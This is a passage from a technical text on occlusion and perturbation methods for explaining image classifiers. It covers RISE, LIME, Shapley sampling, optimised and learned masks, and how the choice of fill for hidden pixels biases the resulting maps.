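The result also depends on the keep probability p, the chance that each region stays visible. The gap between a and an irrelevant region is (1 − p)² in the max case and p(1 − p) in the product case. With p = 0.9, the gaps are 0.01 and 0.09, so redundant evidence nearly disappears from the map, as it does with single-region occlusion. With p = 0.1, they are 0.81 and 0.09, so redundant evidence dominates.

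Random sampling adds noise. Petsiuk and colleagues show maps with background speckle that the method could not remove, especially for objects of varying sizes. Some of this noise is avoidable. Suppose a classifier gives every masked image a score of 1. Each pixel is visible in about 2,000 of 4,000 masks, but the exact number typically varies by about 32. Because the formula divides by the expected number instead of the actual one, the map varies by about 1.6% across pixels even though the score never changes. Dividing by the actual count for each pixel makes this map flat.

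The map is also noisy when the classifier recognizes a class only if several cells are visible together. If ten particular cells are required, only about four masks in 4,000 keep all ten, and the whole map depends on those four images. Using more masks helps, but the number needed doubles with each additional required cell.

### Fitting a linear model to superpixels

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the paper with the wolves and huskies, also hides several regions at once, but it fits a simple model to the results instead of averaging them. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe how the standard software handles images:

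1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour or brightness.
2. Make 1,000 copies of the image and hide each superpixel in each copy with probability 1/2, replacing it with its average colour. (This fill has distortions of its own, which the next section covers.)
3. Run the classifier on the copies.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the list of visible superpixels, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
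5. Highlight the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually five.

The model in step 4 has the form w_0 + w_1 z_1 + … + w_d z_d, where z_j is 1 if superpixel j is visible and 0 if not. LIME chooses the coefficients w that minimise the weighted sum of squared errors plus a small penalty on large coefficients. By default, a copy's weight is exp(−D²/(2 × 0.25²)), where D is 1 minus the square root of the fraction of superpixels still visible.

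With 60 superpixels, the average number in Garreau and Mardaoui's photographs, LIME's fitted model describes the classifier's behaviour on pictures with roughly half of their area missing. About 97% of the masked copies have between 22 and 38 superpixels hidden, and their weights range only from about 0.72 to 0.29, so the weighting does little to keep the explanation local, or close to the original image, as intended. The original LIME paper describes a different scheme, which draws the number of visible superpixels at random and so produces more copies with few superpixels hidden than the software does.

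Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what the coefficients converge to as the number of copies grows. When all copies have equal weight, the coefficient of superpixel j is

w_j = 2 × ( E[score | j visible] − E[score] )

This is twice the difference between the superpixel's RISE value and the average score. It equals 2 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.5 in the max case and 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5 in the product case, the same as the Shapley values. The two measures no longer agree when there are more than two regions. The next table shows the values when the evidence lies in five regions, any one of which is enough (max) or all of which are necessary (product).

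| Method | Max of five: relevant region | Max of five: irrelevant region | Product of five: relevant region | Product of five: irrelevant region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding one region at a time | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| RISE, keep probability 0.5 | 1 | 0.969 | 0.0625 | 0.031 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0 |

The five Shapley values add up to 1, but the five LIME coefficients add up to only 0.31. In general, LIME gives each of p such regions a coefficient of 1/2^(p−1). Garreau and Mardaoui confirmed this for the product case by running LIME on a handwritten digit with an artificial detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel in a chosen shape is bright. They consider it sensible that LIME divides the importance evenly, but the total shrinks as the evidence spreads over more regions.

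The explanation therefore depends on how the image is divided into superpixels. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) explains that the regression runs on the list of visible regions, not on the image itself, so no explanation can be finer than the segmentation. In the detector experiment, the coefficient halves as soon as the shape crosses into a second superpixel, even slightly. An important object split into five superpixels may rank below a less important object that fits into one, and so fall out of the top five.

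A linear model also can't represent "either" or "both". In the max case, the best fit is 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b, which predicts 1.25 for the untouched image instead of 1. In the product case, it is −0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b, which predicts 0.75. Both fits explain only two thirds of the variance in the score. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may be unfaithful if the classifier is highly non-linear near the image, and suggest showing users how well the linear model fits. Users could then see the poor fit in both of these cases, but a picture with five highlighted superpixels doesn't show it.

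LIME runs the classifier 1,000 times by default, which is fewer than RISE does, although in 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes per image with a large network.

### Sampling the Shapley values

Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoid the exponential number of runs by drawing random orders. Each order gives one credit for every region, and the average over orders approaches the Shapley value. With 49 patches, an order takes 48 new runs, because the fully hidden and fully visible images are the same for all orders. A hundred orders take 4,802 runs, about as many as RISE. In the max case, each order gives a region a credit of either 0 or 1, so after a hundred orders the estimate of a Shapley value of 0.5 still has a standard error of 0.05. That error doesn't matter when two regions share all the credit, but it can be larger than the values themselves when forty regions share it. *Fair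 Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) divides each image into 250 superpixels and uses 5,000 samples.

Lundberg and Lee found a more economical route, which they call Kernel SHAP. They proved that LIME's regression produces exact Shapley values if it covers every combination, drops the penalty on large coefficients, and gives a combination of s visible regions out of M the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

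where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s regions from M. The formula is infinite when nothing or everything is visible, which forces the fitted model to match the score exactly in those two cases. With 49 patches, the 49 combinations that hide a single patch have a total weight of 1, while all the combinations that hide 24 patches share a total of 0.08. Kernel SHAP therefore relies mostly on images that are nearly complete or nearly empty, which LIME's default sampling almost never produces. In practice, the regression uses only a sample of the combinations, so its results are also estimates.

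### Optimised masks

RISE, LIME and Shapley sampling all try many masks and combine the results. Another approach is to search for a single mask with a large effect. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, set up two versions of this search. In the deletion version, the mask m has a value of 1 where the image stays as it is and 0 where it disappears, usually under a blur. The search minimises

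λ Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + score(x masked by m)

where u runs over the pixels. The first term charges for each hidden pixel and the second rewards a low score, so the result is a small region whose removal destroys the classification. The preservation version minimises λ Σ_u m(u) − score(x masked by m), which finds a small region that is enough to keep the score high.

Using the deletion and preservation masks together distinguishes the max case from the product case, which have the same Shapley values. In the max case, the deletion mask has to hide both regions, while the preservation mask keeps only a or b, chosen arbitrarily. In the product case, the deletion mask hides only one region, chosen arbitrarily, and the preservation mask keeps both. Either mask alone can therefore leave out one of the two regions.

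Fong and Vedaldi find the mask by gradient descent, adjusting all the mask values at each step to improve the objective. This requires derivatives of the score, so the method isn't truly black-box, despite the paper's title. The initial mask blurs the smallest central disc that lowers the score by 99% of the difference between the original image's score and the fully blurred image's score. The starting point matters in the max case, where a search that starts from the untouched image and hides one region at a time would gain nothing from its first step.

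A search this flexible can find masks that exploit quirks of the network. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the network no longer recognised a cup after the search added structured swirls along its rim. In another, the search left a pole in place and drew sharp, unnatural marks in the sky. Both masks lower the score, but they show how to fool the network rather than which parts of the image it normally uses. Constant colours and noise make such masks more likely than blur does, because they can create sharp contrasts.

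The full objective therefore has two additions:

λ₁ Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + λ₂ Σ_u ‖∇m(u)‖^β + average of score(x shifted by τ, masked by m)

The middle term discourages fine patterns by penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values (∇m is the local slope of the mask). The last term averages the score over small random shifts τ of up to three pixels, so a pattern that works only in one exact position has little effect on the average. The search also uses a coarse grid of 28 by 28 values, which it enlarges and blurs. It takes 300 steps per image.

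Fong and Vedaldi tested whether the masks covered real evidence by blurring them further, converting them to black-and-white shapes and applying the simplified masks to 5,000 images with all three fills. The scores still fell quickly, which would be unlikely if the effect had depended on fine detail in the masks. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon but not the jar of sauce. Blurring each object by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more. The training photographs for that class appeared to contain more spoons than jars.

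The weights λ₁ and λ₂ trade the score against the mask's size and smoothness, which have no common unit, and different weights give different masks with no clear way to compare them. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) instead fixes the mask's area in advance. Among sufficiently smooth masks that keep exactly a fraction a of the image, it looks for the one with the highest score. It repeats the search for 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image, and calls a mask extremal if it has the smallest area that reaches a chosen score, normally that of the untouched image.

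To enforce the mask's area, the method sorts all the mask values from smallest to largest and compares them with an ideal list, which has zeros for the hidden fraction followed by ones for the visible fraction. The penalty is the squared difference between the two lists, multiplied by a large constant. To make the mask smooth, each pixel of the final mask takes the largest value in its neighbourhood after a discount for distance. This limits how quickly the mask can change but keeps values of 1 at 1, whereas ordinary blurring would lower them.

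Each area takes 1,600 steps, so six areas need 9,600 forward and backward passes, about as much work as a large RISE map with a backward pass added to each forward pass. Artefacts also remain a risk, because the smoothness rule limits the shapes the search can use, but the search still picks the most extreme one. In one of the paper's examples, showing about 15% of a photograph of a porcupine gives a higher score than showing all of it. The rest of the picture may contain evidence against "porcupine", or the search may have found a mask shape that happens to raise the score. Repeating the test with a different fill or a slightly shifted mask would help to distinguish these explanations.

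### Networks trained to rank pixels

All these methods start from scratch for every image, whereas a trained mask predictor does most of its computation once, during training. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, attach a second network, Ra-NEM, to a classifier whose weights stay fixed. Ra-NEM takes the outputs of the classifier's intermediate layers as input and outputs one importance score per pixel, and these scores rank the pixels.

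For each training image, the procedure picks a number k at random, keeps the k highest-ranked pixels and replaces the others with black, blur or noise. It then adjusts Ra-NEM to raise the probability of the class that the classifier chose for the full image. Since k varies, the ranking has to work for small and large regions alike. (The average score over all k is the area under the insertion curve, so Ra-NEM trains on one of the measures that researchers use to evaluate maps.)

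Choosing the top k pixels is a yes-or-no decision for each pixel, so it has no useful gradient. Møller and colleagues use a hard cut-off to make the masked image but calculate the gradients as if the cut-off were a smooth curve. They also add Gumbel noise to the pixel scores before sorting, which is equivalent to drawing k pixels at random, with higher-ranked pixels more likely to be chosen. This means lower-ranked pixels are sometimes tested too.

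Training Ra-NEM took 12 to 16 minutes on 10,000 unlabelled photographs, depending on the classifier. Each map then took about 0.004 seconds, compared with 12.8 seconds for RISE. For ResNet50, a widely used network, Ra-NEM takes less time overall than RISE after about 76 images, even including training. On a measure that combines insertion and deletion curves, its ranking was the best of nine methods for three of the four classifiers. For the fourth, VGG16, it came fifth with a score of 0.395, compared with 0.532 for RISE. Møller and colleagues suspect that this is because Ra-NEM predicts a ranking from what it learned on other images and never tests it on the image being explained. Sometimes it highlights the wrong area.

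The mathematical argument for the method assumes what Møller and colleagues call monotonicity. Let T_n be the set of n regions that gives the highest score when only those regions are visible. Monotonicity means that T_1 lies inside T_2, T_2 inside T_3, and so on. If it holds, the regions can be ranked so that the first n are T_n for every n.

The max and product cases both pass this test, even with a third region c that the network ignores, but only because of ties. In the product case, each region scores 0 on its own, so a can count as the best single region, and the best pair is a and b. In the max case, a is again a best single region, and a with b is a best pair. However, a with c is an equally good pair, so the training objective barely favors b over c. It does so only because the random noise sometimes pushes a out of the top k, which makes b useful as a substitute.

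When some regions count only together and another counts alone, the best pair of regions may not include the best single region. Suppose the score is max(a × b, 0.6 × c), where a, b and c stand for a dog's eyes, muzzle and collar, and each is 1 if the region is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The best single region is the collar, which scores 0.6, but the best pair is the eyes and muzzle, which score 1. Revealing the collar first gives scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 1, an average of 0.73. Revealing the eyes and muzzle first gives 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.67. Training on the average therefore puts the collar first. If the collar scored 0.4 instead of 0.6, the average for revealing it first would fall to 0.6 and the order would reverse.

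Fong and colleagues report that in 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the best achievable score rose or stayed level as the visible area grew, up to the area of the extremal mask. This property is weaker than monotonicity. In the dog example, the best scores for one, two and three regions are 0.6, 1 and 1, which never fall, although the best selection changes completely from one region to two.

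Møller and colleagues concede that monotonicity is probably unrealistic for many real models, but point out that Ra-NEM can be trained without it. They add that any method with a single map per image implicitly assumes monotonicity, since the alternative is a separate map for each size of region. Shitole and colleagues replace the single map with a graph that starts from several sufficient regions and shows how the classifier's confidence falls as patches are removed from each. In a study with 100 participants, people who saw these graphs did better than people who saw ordinary heatmaps at predicting which of two partly hidden images would get the higher score.

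## Choosing what replaces the hidden pixels

A convolutional network can't skip part of an image. Its filters slide over a complete grid of numbers, so the only way to hide a region is to replace its pixels with others. An occlusion map therefore compares the original picture with a set of altered pictures, whose appearance depends on the replacement pixels.

A model with a single pixel shows how much this matters. Let the score be w × x, where x is the pixel's brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let b be the brightness of the fill. Hiding the pixel lowers the score by wx − wb, so its attribution is

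w(x − b)

With w = 2 and x = 0.5, a black fill (b = 0) gives +1, a mid-grey fill (b = 0.5) gives 0 and a white fill (b = 1) gives −1. Depending on the fill, the same pixel supports the class, has no effect or counts against it. All three results are correct, because each measures a different change to the image. By the same formula, a region that already matches the fill scores 0, however large its weight.

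Software often subtracts the average colour of the training images before it passes a picture to the network, so the colour of pixels set to zero depends on when they are set. Pixels set to zero before the subtraction are black, while those set to zero afterwards have the average colour, which for ImageNet is a mid-grey.

The fill can also change how a deep network responds to the parts of the image that are still visible. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this kind of distortion missingness bias. Each common fill distorts the response in a different way.

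### Flat colours, blur and noise

A map made with a flat colour shows how the score changes when part of the picture becomes a plain patch. People choose black or grey hoping it is neutral, but Jain and colleagues point out that this idea comes from very simple models and has little justification when only part of the input is masked.

Filling a superpixel with one flat colour can hide too little of its content. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) tested LIME on a photograph of a band-aid with eight rules for choosing the fill colour, including black, the average of the superpixel, the average of its neighbours and the median along the image border. LIME did not rank the band-aid as the most important superpixel under any of these rules. Failures like this occur when the fill resembles the original colour, or when the outline of the hidden superpixel reveals what was in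 it.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, took 1,000 photographs of birds and replaced the area inside each bird's outline with different fills. A standard network had classified 92.3% of the original photographs correctly. It still gave the right species for 26.4% of the images when the bird was blurred, 13.3% when it was replaced with grey, 8.9% when another network painted in some background, and 4.4% when it was replaced with noise. Some of these correct answers may come from the habitat, which stayed visible. A low figure also doesn't prove that the fill removed the bird cleanly, because a fill that made the network label every picture a jigsaw puzzle would score 0%.

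That example is realistic. When Agarwal and Nguyen greyed out random superpixels in 200 photographs, as LIME does, the classifier's top label for about 20.5% of the 100,000 resulting images was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods" (a fungus). In one photograph, a grey square over part of a freight car lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out the background and leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003.

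A sliding window hides much less of the image, but it has the same problem. With a 53-pixel grey square, the probability changed by an average of 0.09 even when the square lay outside the box around the object. With a painted-in background, the average change was 0.04. The difference comes from the fill. Part of the remaining 0.04 may be a real effect, since networks do use context.

Blur keeps the colours and coarse shapes of the hidden region, so a map made with it mostly shows where the classifier depends on fine detail. Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photographs and found that the network still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess among 1,000 classes. The map will understate the importance of objects that the network recognises by colour and of smooth regions such as a clear sky, which blurring barely changes.

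Noise destroys colour and shape but adds sharp contrasts between neighbouring pixels. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) found that maps made with noise, blur or the average colour tended to mark more stray areas than maps made with generated content. It suggests that these fills may cause false responses in the edge filters of a network's early layers. Noise also varies between draws, so the value from a single noisy patch is unreliable.

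### Averaging over plausible contents

Another approach is to fill the hidden region with many different contents and average the classifier's scores. This differs from filling the region once with the average content. Suppose a pixel is always black or white in real images, and the score is 1 for either colour but 0 for grey, which was absent from the model's training images. Replacing a white pixel with the average, mid-grey, lowers the score by 1. Averaging the scores for black and white gives a drop of 1 − (1 + 1)/2 = 0. This is the better answer because no realistic value of the pixel affects the score.

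Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, apply this idea to images under the name prediction difference analysis. They estimate the probability of class c without region r as

p(c | rest) = Σ_v p(v | rest) × p(c | rest, v)

where v runs over the possible contents of the region and "rest" is everything outside it. The first factor is how likely that content is, given its surroundings, and the second is the classifier's output with that content in place.

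Nobody can list all possible contents, so the method draws samples. In the simpler version, called marginal sampling, the samples are patches from the same position in other photographs, which ignores the surroundings. In conditional sampling, a multivariate normal distribution generates patches that fit the pixels around the hole. This distribution describes each pixel's average value and how pixels vary together. For each position of a 10-pixel window, Zintgraf and colleagues draw 10 samples, average the class probabilities, and compare the result with the original probability:

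log₂ odds(c | whole image) − log₂ odds(c | rest), where odds = p/(1 − p)

Each pixel then gets the average over all the windows that covered it. Log odds don't flatten near 1 as probabilities do.

Sampling the replacement pixels is slow. A window that moves one pixel at a time has 46,225 positions on a 224-pixel image, so drawing 10 samples at each position takes 462,250 runs of the classifier. Analysing one image took Zintgraf and colleagues an average of 20, 30 or 70 minutes, depending on the network.

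Conditional sampling also changes the meaning of the map, because a region gets credit only if it matters to the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours. In the one-pixel model, if the surroundings determine x exactly, every sample has b = x and the attribution is 0 for any w. A patch in the middle of a zebra's flank may therefore get little credit even if the classifier relies on stripes, because the surrounding stripes reveal its content. Zintgraf and colleagues consider this an advantage, since it removes redundant pixels and concentrates the map on the object. This is useful for finding what a patch adds to its surroundings, but not for finding which pixels the classifier uses.

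The samples are crude. Zintgraf and colleagues generally conditioned on a patch only 4 pixels wider than the window, or 2 pixels on each side, and samples from a normal distribution can't reproduce an ear or a wheel. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, add that a sampled patch can introduce unexpected evidence. Redundant evidence still gets no credit, even after averaging over the samples.

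Gu and Tresp avoid fills by cutting out a patch, enlarging it to the network's full input size and classifying it alone. The classifier then has to recognise a fragment at an unfamiliar scale and position, so the method is unsuitable for networks trained on centred objects, such as handwritten digits.

### Generated fills

An inpainting network, or inpainter, is trained on many photographs to fill in missing parts of an image. Chang and colleagues use one to search for the region that would change the classifier's output most if plausible content replaced it. Agarwal and Nguyen use one in the ordinary sliding-window method, replacing the grey square with the inpainter's output.

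Generated fills improve the maps modestly. On ImageNet photographs, the error in locating the object fell from 41.9% with a grey square to 38.95% with the inpainter, but drawing a box around the entire image gives an error of about 39%. A map can locate the object without showing which pixels the classifier relied on, so the smaller spurious changes outside the object are better evidence for generated fills than this test.

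An inpainter can also restore the object it was meant to remove, which a flat colour can't do. *Inpainting Insights* includes a photograph in which the mask covers three rose hips but leaves traces of them at its edge. From these traces, the inpainting network LaMa painted the rose hips back in. A wider mask covered the traces, and LaMa painted background instead. In other examples, widening the mask by 8 pixels made the classifier's confidence fall sharply. Without the widening, the map would have marked the object as unimportant because it was still in the image after inpainting. But a wider mask also covers parts of neighbouring regions. On the measure of explanation quality that Lindl and colleagues used, widening by 3 pixels gave a better average than 0, 5 or 8.

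More realistic pictures don't guarantee better maps. Lindl and colleagues compared real and altered photographs using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a network's internal features. The distance was 6.7 for LaMa, 30.5 for flat colours and 56.5 for DeepFill, the older inpainter that Agarwal and Nguyen used. By this measure, DeepFill's pictures were less like real photographs than those with flat patches. But an inpainter that restored every hidden object would be useless as a fill, and it would also get an excellent score.

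Studies disagree on whether inpainting makes explanations more stable. Agarwal and Nguyen found that LIME's maps varied less between random sets of masks when they used DeepFill instead of grey. Lindl and colleagues found the opposite when they ranked the top ten superpixels over repeated runs. Agreement was 0.889 for flat colours, 0.852 for LaMa and 0.723 for DeepFill, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two teams used different classifiers, sample sizes and measures, so neither result is conclusive. In Lindl and colleagues' tests, an explanation took about 4 seconds with flat colours, 9 with DeepFill and 12 with LaMa.

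The size of the region to fill also matters. When DeepFill had to fill in everything around a bird, it copied feathers and beaks into the background. Agarwal and Nguyen therefore recommend removing a small region rather than keeping one and filling in the rest. Chang and colleagues prefer to keep a small region, because a search for pixels to delete can succeed by raising the score of any of the 999 other classes, which makes it easy to fool the network. Newer generators still have trouble with large regions. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to replace pixels with content that fits the classifier's second choice of label. It replaces at most half of the image, because beyond that the generator often just adds another object.

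A map made with an inpainter depends on two networks, the classifier and the inpainter. If a region gets little credit, the classifier's output may not depend on it, or the inpainter may have filled it with something equivalent. You can usually tell which by looking at the filled images.

### Dropping a vision transformer's tokens

Some networks can leave out part of an image instead of replacing it. A vision transformer divides the image into patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The later layers use self-attention to exchange information between tokens, and they accept any number of them. To hide a patch, Jain and colleagues delete its token after the position has been added and pass the remaining tokens to these layers.

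Jain and colleagues compared removing patches from a transformer (ViT-S, 22 million weights) with blacking them out in a convolutional network (ResNet-50, 26 million weights). They used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches. They removed or blacked out the patches in random order, most relevant first, or least relevant first, judging relevance by a gradient map of a ResNet-50.

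With half of the patches blacked out at random, ResNet-50 predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", far too often, whereas ViT-S continued to spread its predictions almost evenly over the classes. For one photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing, while ViT-S predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug".

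Individual predictions also changed quickly, even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. If those patches were irrelevant, losing their content can't explain the change. The gradient map is only a rough guide to relevance, but the type of error also suggests that lost content wasn't the cause. Jain and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to measure how close in meaning each new label was to the old one. By the time a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new labels were mostly unrelated to the picture, while those of ViT-S were still related to it.

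The result held for other convolutional networks, for superpixels, and when the hidden pixels were replaced with the average colour, random colours or random pixels. Blur and very large patches reduced the bias but didn't remove it. ViT-S was much less biased than ResNet-50 even when both had blacked-out pixels, so much of its advantage came from the transformer itself. Dropping tokens reduced its bias further.

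The bias also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to 0 or 1, and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, explanations of the same prediction agreed barely more than random ones. Dropping tokens requires no fill colour, so the explanations agree perfectly by construction, but this doesn't show that they are right. Removing the top-ranked patches gives better evidence. ViT-S changed its predictions faster when it lost the patches from its own explanation than when it lost those from another model's explanation or a random one. For ResNet-50, removing the patches from any of the explanations, including the random one, had about the same effect.

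Retraining with half of the patches missing largely fixed the problem in ResNet-50. Its predictions became more stable, and its LIME explanations now beat random ones. The same training hardly changed ViT-S. However, the retrained ResNet-50 has different weights, so a map of it may not hold for the original.

These experiments count most against methods such as LIME and RISE, which hide about half of the image at a time. A 32-pixel window hides only 2% of a 224-pixel image, and its effect may be much smaller. Dropping tokens requires access to the network's internals, works only for suitable architectures, and can't hide less than a whole patch. The transformer may also never have been trained on incomplete sets of tokens, and it could in principle still detect the shape of the gap from the positions of the remaining tokens.

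### Correcting the outputs with MCal

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the fill and the network alone and correct the logits instead. Their method, MCal, takes the list z of m logits and computes

R(z) = Wz + v

where W is an m by m table of weights and v is a list of m constants. To fit W and v, they run the frozen classifier on complete images and on copies with missing patches. They then adjust the correction until the copies get the same labels as the originals, as far as possible. The training objective is convex, meaning that it has no false minima in which the search could get stuck. A classifier with four classes needs only 20 numbers, and all the fits that Sridhar and colleagues timed took 5 seconds or less.

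They define missingness bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of class frequencies:

Σ_c q_c × log(q_c / p_c)

Here p_c is the share of complete images that the classifier puts in class c, and q_c is the share after patches are removed. If the classifier splits the complete images evenly between two classes but puts 90% of the masked images in one of them, the bias is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 = 0.37. Because the measure compares only class totals, a classifier that mislabelled equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients after masking would have a bias of 0.

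The tests covered eight medical datasets, three of images (brain scans, chest X-rays and breast tissue), two of exam questions and three of tables. The image classifier was a vision transformer, and black patches biased it too. In one brain scan, masking irrelevant areas changed its answer from "tumour" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did, but retraining gave the lowest bias on the brain scans, 0.00067. After retraining, the bias was 0.027 on the chest X-rays and 0.022 on the breast tissue.

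These results come from a set of corrections, each fitted to a different fraction of missing patches. A single correction for all fractions usually did worse than retraining. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. The correction can overfit when there are many classes, because with 1,000 classes W would need about a million numbers unless it is restricted to its diagonal.

Explanations also seemed to improve. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP rankings for the corrected model scored better on sufficiency, which measures the drop in confidence when only the top-ranked patches remain visible. But MCal is trained to give masked images the label of the complete image, so this drop can shrink even if the rankings are no better.

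Sridhar and colleagues say that MCal turns the classifier into a new one, which they expect people to deploy. A corrected map therefore describes the model that makes a hospital's decisions only if the hospital deploys the new classifier. If it keeps the old one, the map describes a model with the same internal features but different outputs.

For logit maps, simple algebra shows how close. If the same correction applies to the complete and the occluded image, v cancels out, and the corrected drop for class c is

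Σ_k W_ck × (drop in logit k)

The corrected map is therefore a weighted sum of the original maps for all the classes, with the same weights everywhere in the image. It can cancel a pattern that the fill adds to several classes at once, but it adds no information to the original maps. MCal also offers little for small sliding windows, because the image corrections were fitted in steps of one sixteenth of the patches and a 32-pixel window hides so little that the nearest step is zero.

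### Fills for medical images

Black can be a particularly bad fill in medicine, where the diagnosis often depends on brightness. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pressure recordings from the gullet, where low values can mean that normal muscle contractions are absent. With a black fill, the x − b in w(x − b) is then close to zero exactly where the disease is.

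One proposed fill shows the same patient without the disease. It should give the classifier no evidence for the disease, look like a real scan, and differ as little as possible from the original. One way to generate it is to compress the scan into a short code with an autoencoder and adjust the code until the classifier labels the decoded scan healthy. Another, which doesn't use the classifier, is to add noise to the scan and remove the noise with a diffusion model steered towards healthy scans.

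Geiger and colleagues tested the fills with Integrated Gradients, which multiplies the difference between the image and the fill, x − b, by the average gradient along a straight path from the fill to the image. The table shows the share of the attribution that fell outside the region experts had marked as diseased.

| Fill | Gullet pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
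| White | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blur | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Healthy version, autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Healthy version, diffusion | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The healthy versions did best overall, although blur was about as good on the X-rays, and most of the attribution still fell outside the marked region in every case. Part of the improvement comes from the method itself, because x − b is zero wherever the healthy version equals the original, so those pixels get no attribution whatever the classifier does with them. If the classifier relied on a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray and the generator left the label unchanged, the map would wrongly give the label no attribution.

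The same idea could work for occlusion, with each window showing the corresponding part of the healthy scan, but Geiger and colleagues did not test that. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes earlier studies that fill lesions with realistic healthy tissue. A healthy fill works well for finding which visible signs of a disease affect the score. To look for shortcuts, you need a fill that also changes the healthy parts of the image.

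### Checking a map against its fill

Since no fill is neutral for every image and model, the practical solution is to measure how much the fill matters.

1. Make the map with at least three fills of different kinds, such as the average colour, blur and inpainted content. Keep the window, stride and score the same. With a 32-pixel window and a stride of 8, three maps take 1,876 runs.
2. Record the top label at each position as well as the score. A sudden "jigsaw puzzle" or "maze" suggests that the network is responding to the fill.
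3. Compare the highest-ranked positions. Two random selections of 62 positions out of 625 share about six, so an overlap of that size means that the maps agree no better than chance.
4. Choose several regions that should not matter, and hide them with masks of the same size and shape. The resulting drops show how much the score changes when nothing important is missing. A region of interest should exceed them clearly with every fill.

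When fills disagree about a region, the pattern often points to the cause. If the region matters with black and white fills but not with grey, it may already be grey. If it matters with every fill except the inpainted one, the inpainter may have put the object back. Agreement between fills is weaker evidence when all the masks are squares, because a square's edges can affect the network whatever is inside it. Repeating part of the test with another shape can help check for this.

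Control regions should be chosen carefully, because people can be wrong about what is irrelevant. The wolf classifier relied on the snow behind a husky, which looks like a good control. If hiding the background lowers the score by a similar amount with every fill, the classifier may be using the background. Brain scans offer a safer control because they usually have an empty black margin around the head. A grey square there hides no anatomy, so any change in the score comes from the square.

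## Ranking natural images by the model's score

Ranking photographs by score doesn't alter the photographs, so no fill can distort the result. But nobody controls what they contain, and things that usually occur together, such as dogs and grass, also occur together at the top of the ranking.

### The procedure

1. Choose a pool of images. It should resemble the images you want to draw conclusions about and include many from outside the class. A pool that contains only German shepherds can't show whether an empty lawn also gets a high score for "German shepherd".
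2. Run the classifier once on each image, store the logit of the class and sort the images by it.
3. Look at the top of the list, the bottom, and a random sample from in between, with at least nine images from each.
4. Write down what you think raises the score, in a form that could turn out to be wrong, such as "grass raises the score whether or not there is a dog on it".
5. Test this on new images that contain the feature without its usual companions, and on others that contain the companions without the feature.
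6. If you can't find such images, hide the feature in the top-ranked images and record how far the score falls. For comparison, hide a region of the same size elsewhere in each image.

Scoring 50,000 photographs takes 50,000 runs of the model, about as many as making 80 occlusion maps with a 32-pixel window and a stride of 8. Each run gives a score for every class, so the same runs can be used to rank the photographs for any class.

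The random sample shows how common a feature is in the pool. If seven of the top nine images contain people, but six of nine random images do too, people are a poor explanation for the high scores. The lowest-ranked images may show which features lower the class's score.

Logits and probabilities can rank images differently. Suppose that one photograph has a logit of 12 for the class and 8 for the only other class with a non-negligible probability, while another photograph has 9 and 2. The first has the higher logit for the class, but the second has the higher probability (0.999 against 0.982) because the gap between its two logits is larger. If a service rounds probabilities to three decimal places, hundreds of images may also tie at 1.000, which makes the choice of a "top nine" among them arbitrary.

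### Grass in the background

Zeiler and Fergus found that a feature map in the fifth layer of their network responded to grass in the background. Its nine top-ranked image patches showed different foreground objects, so the ranking alone did not suggest grass.

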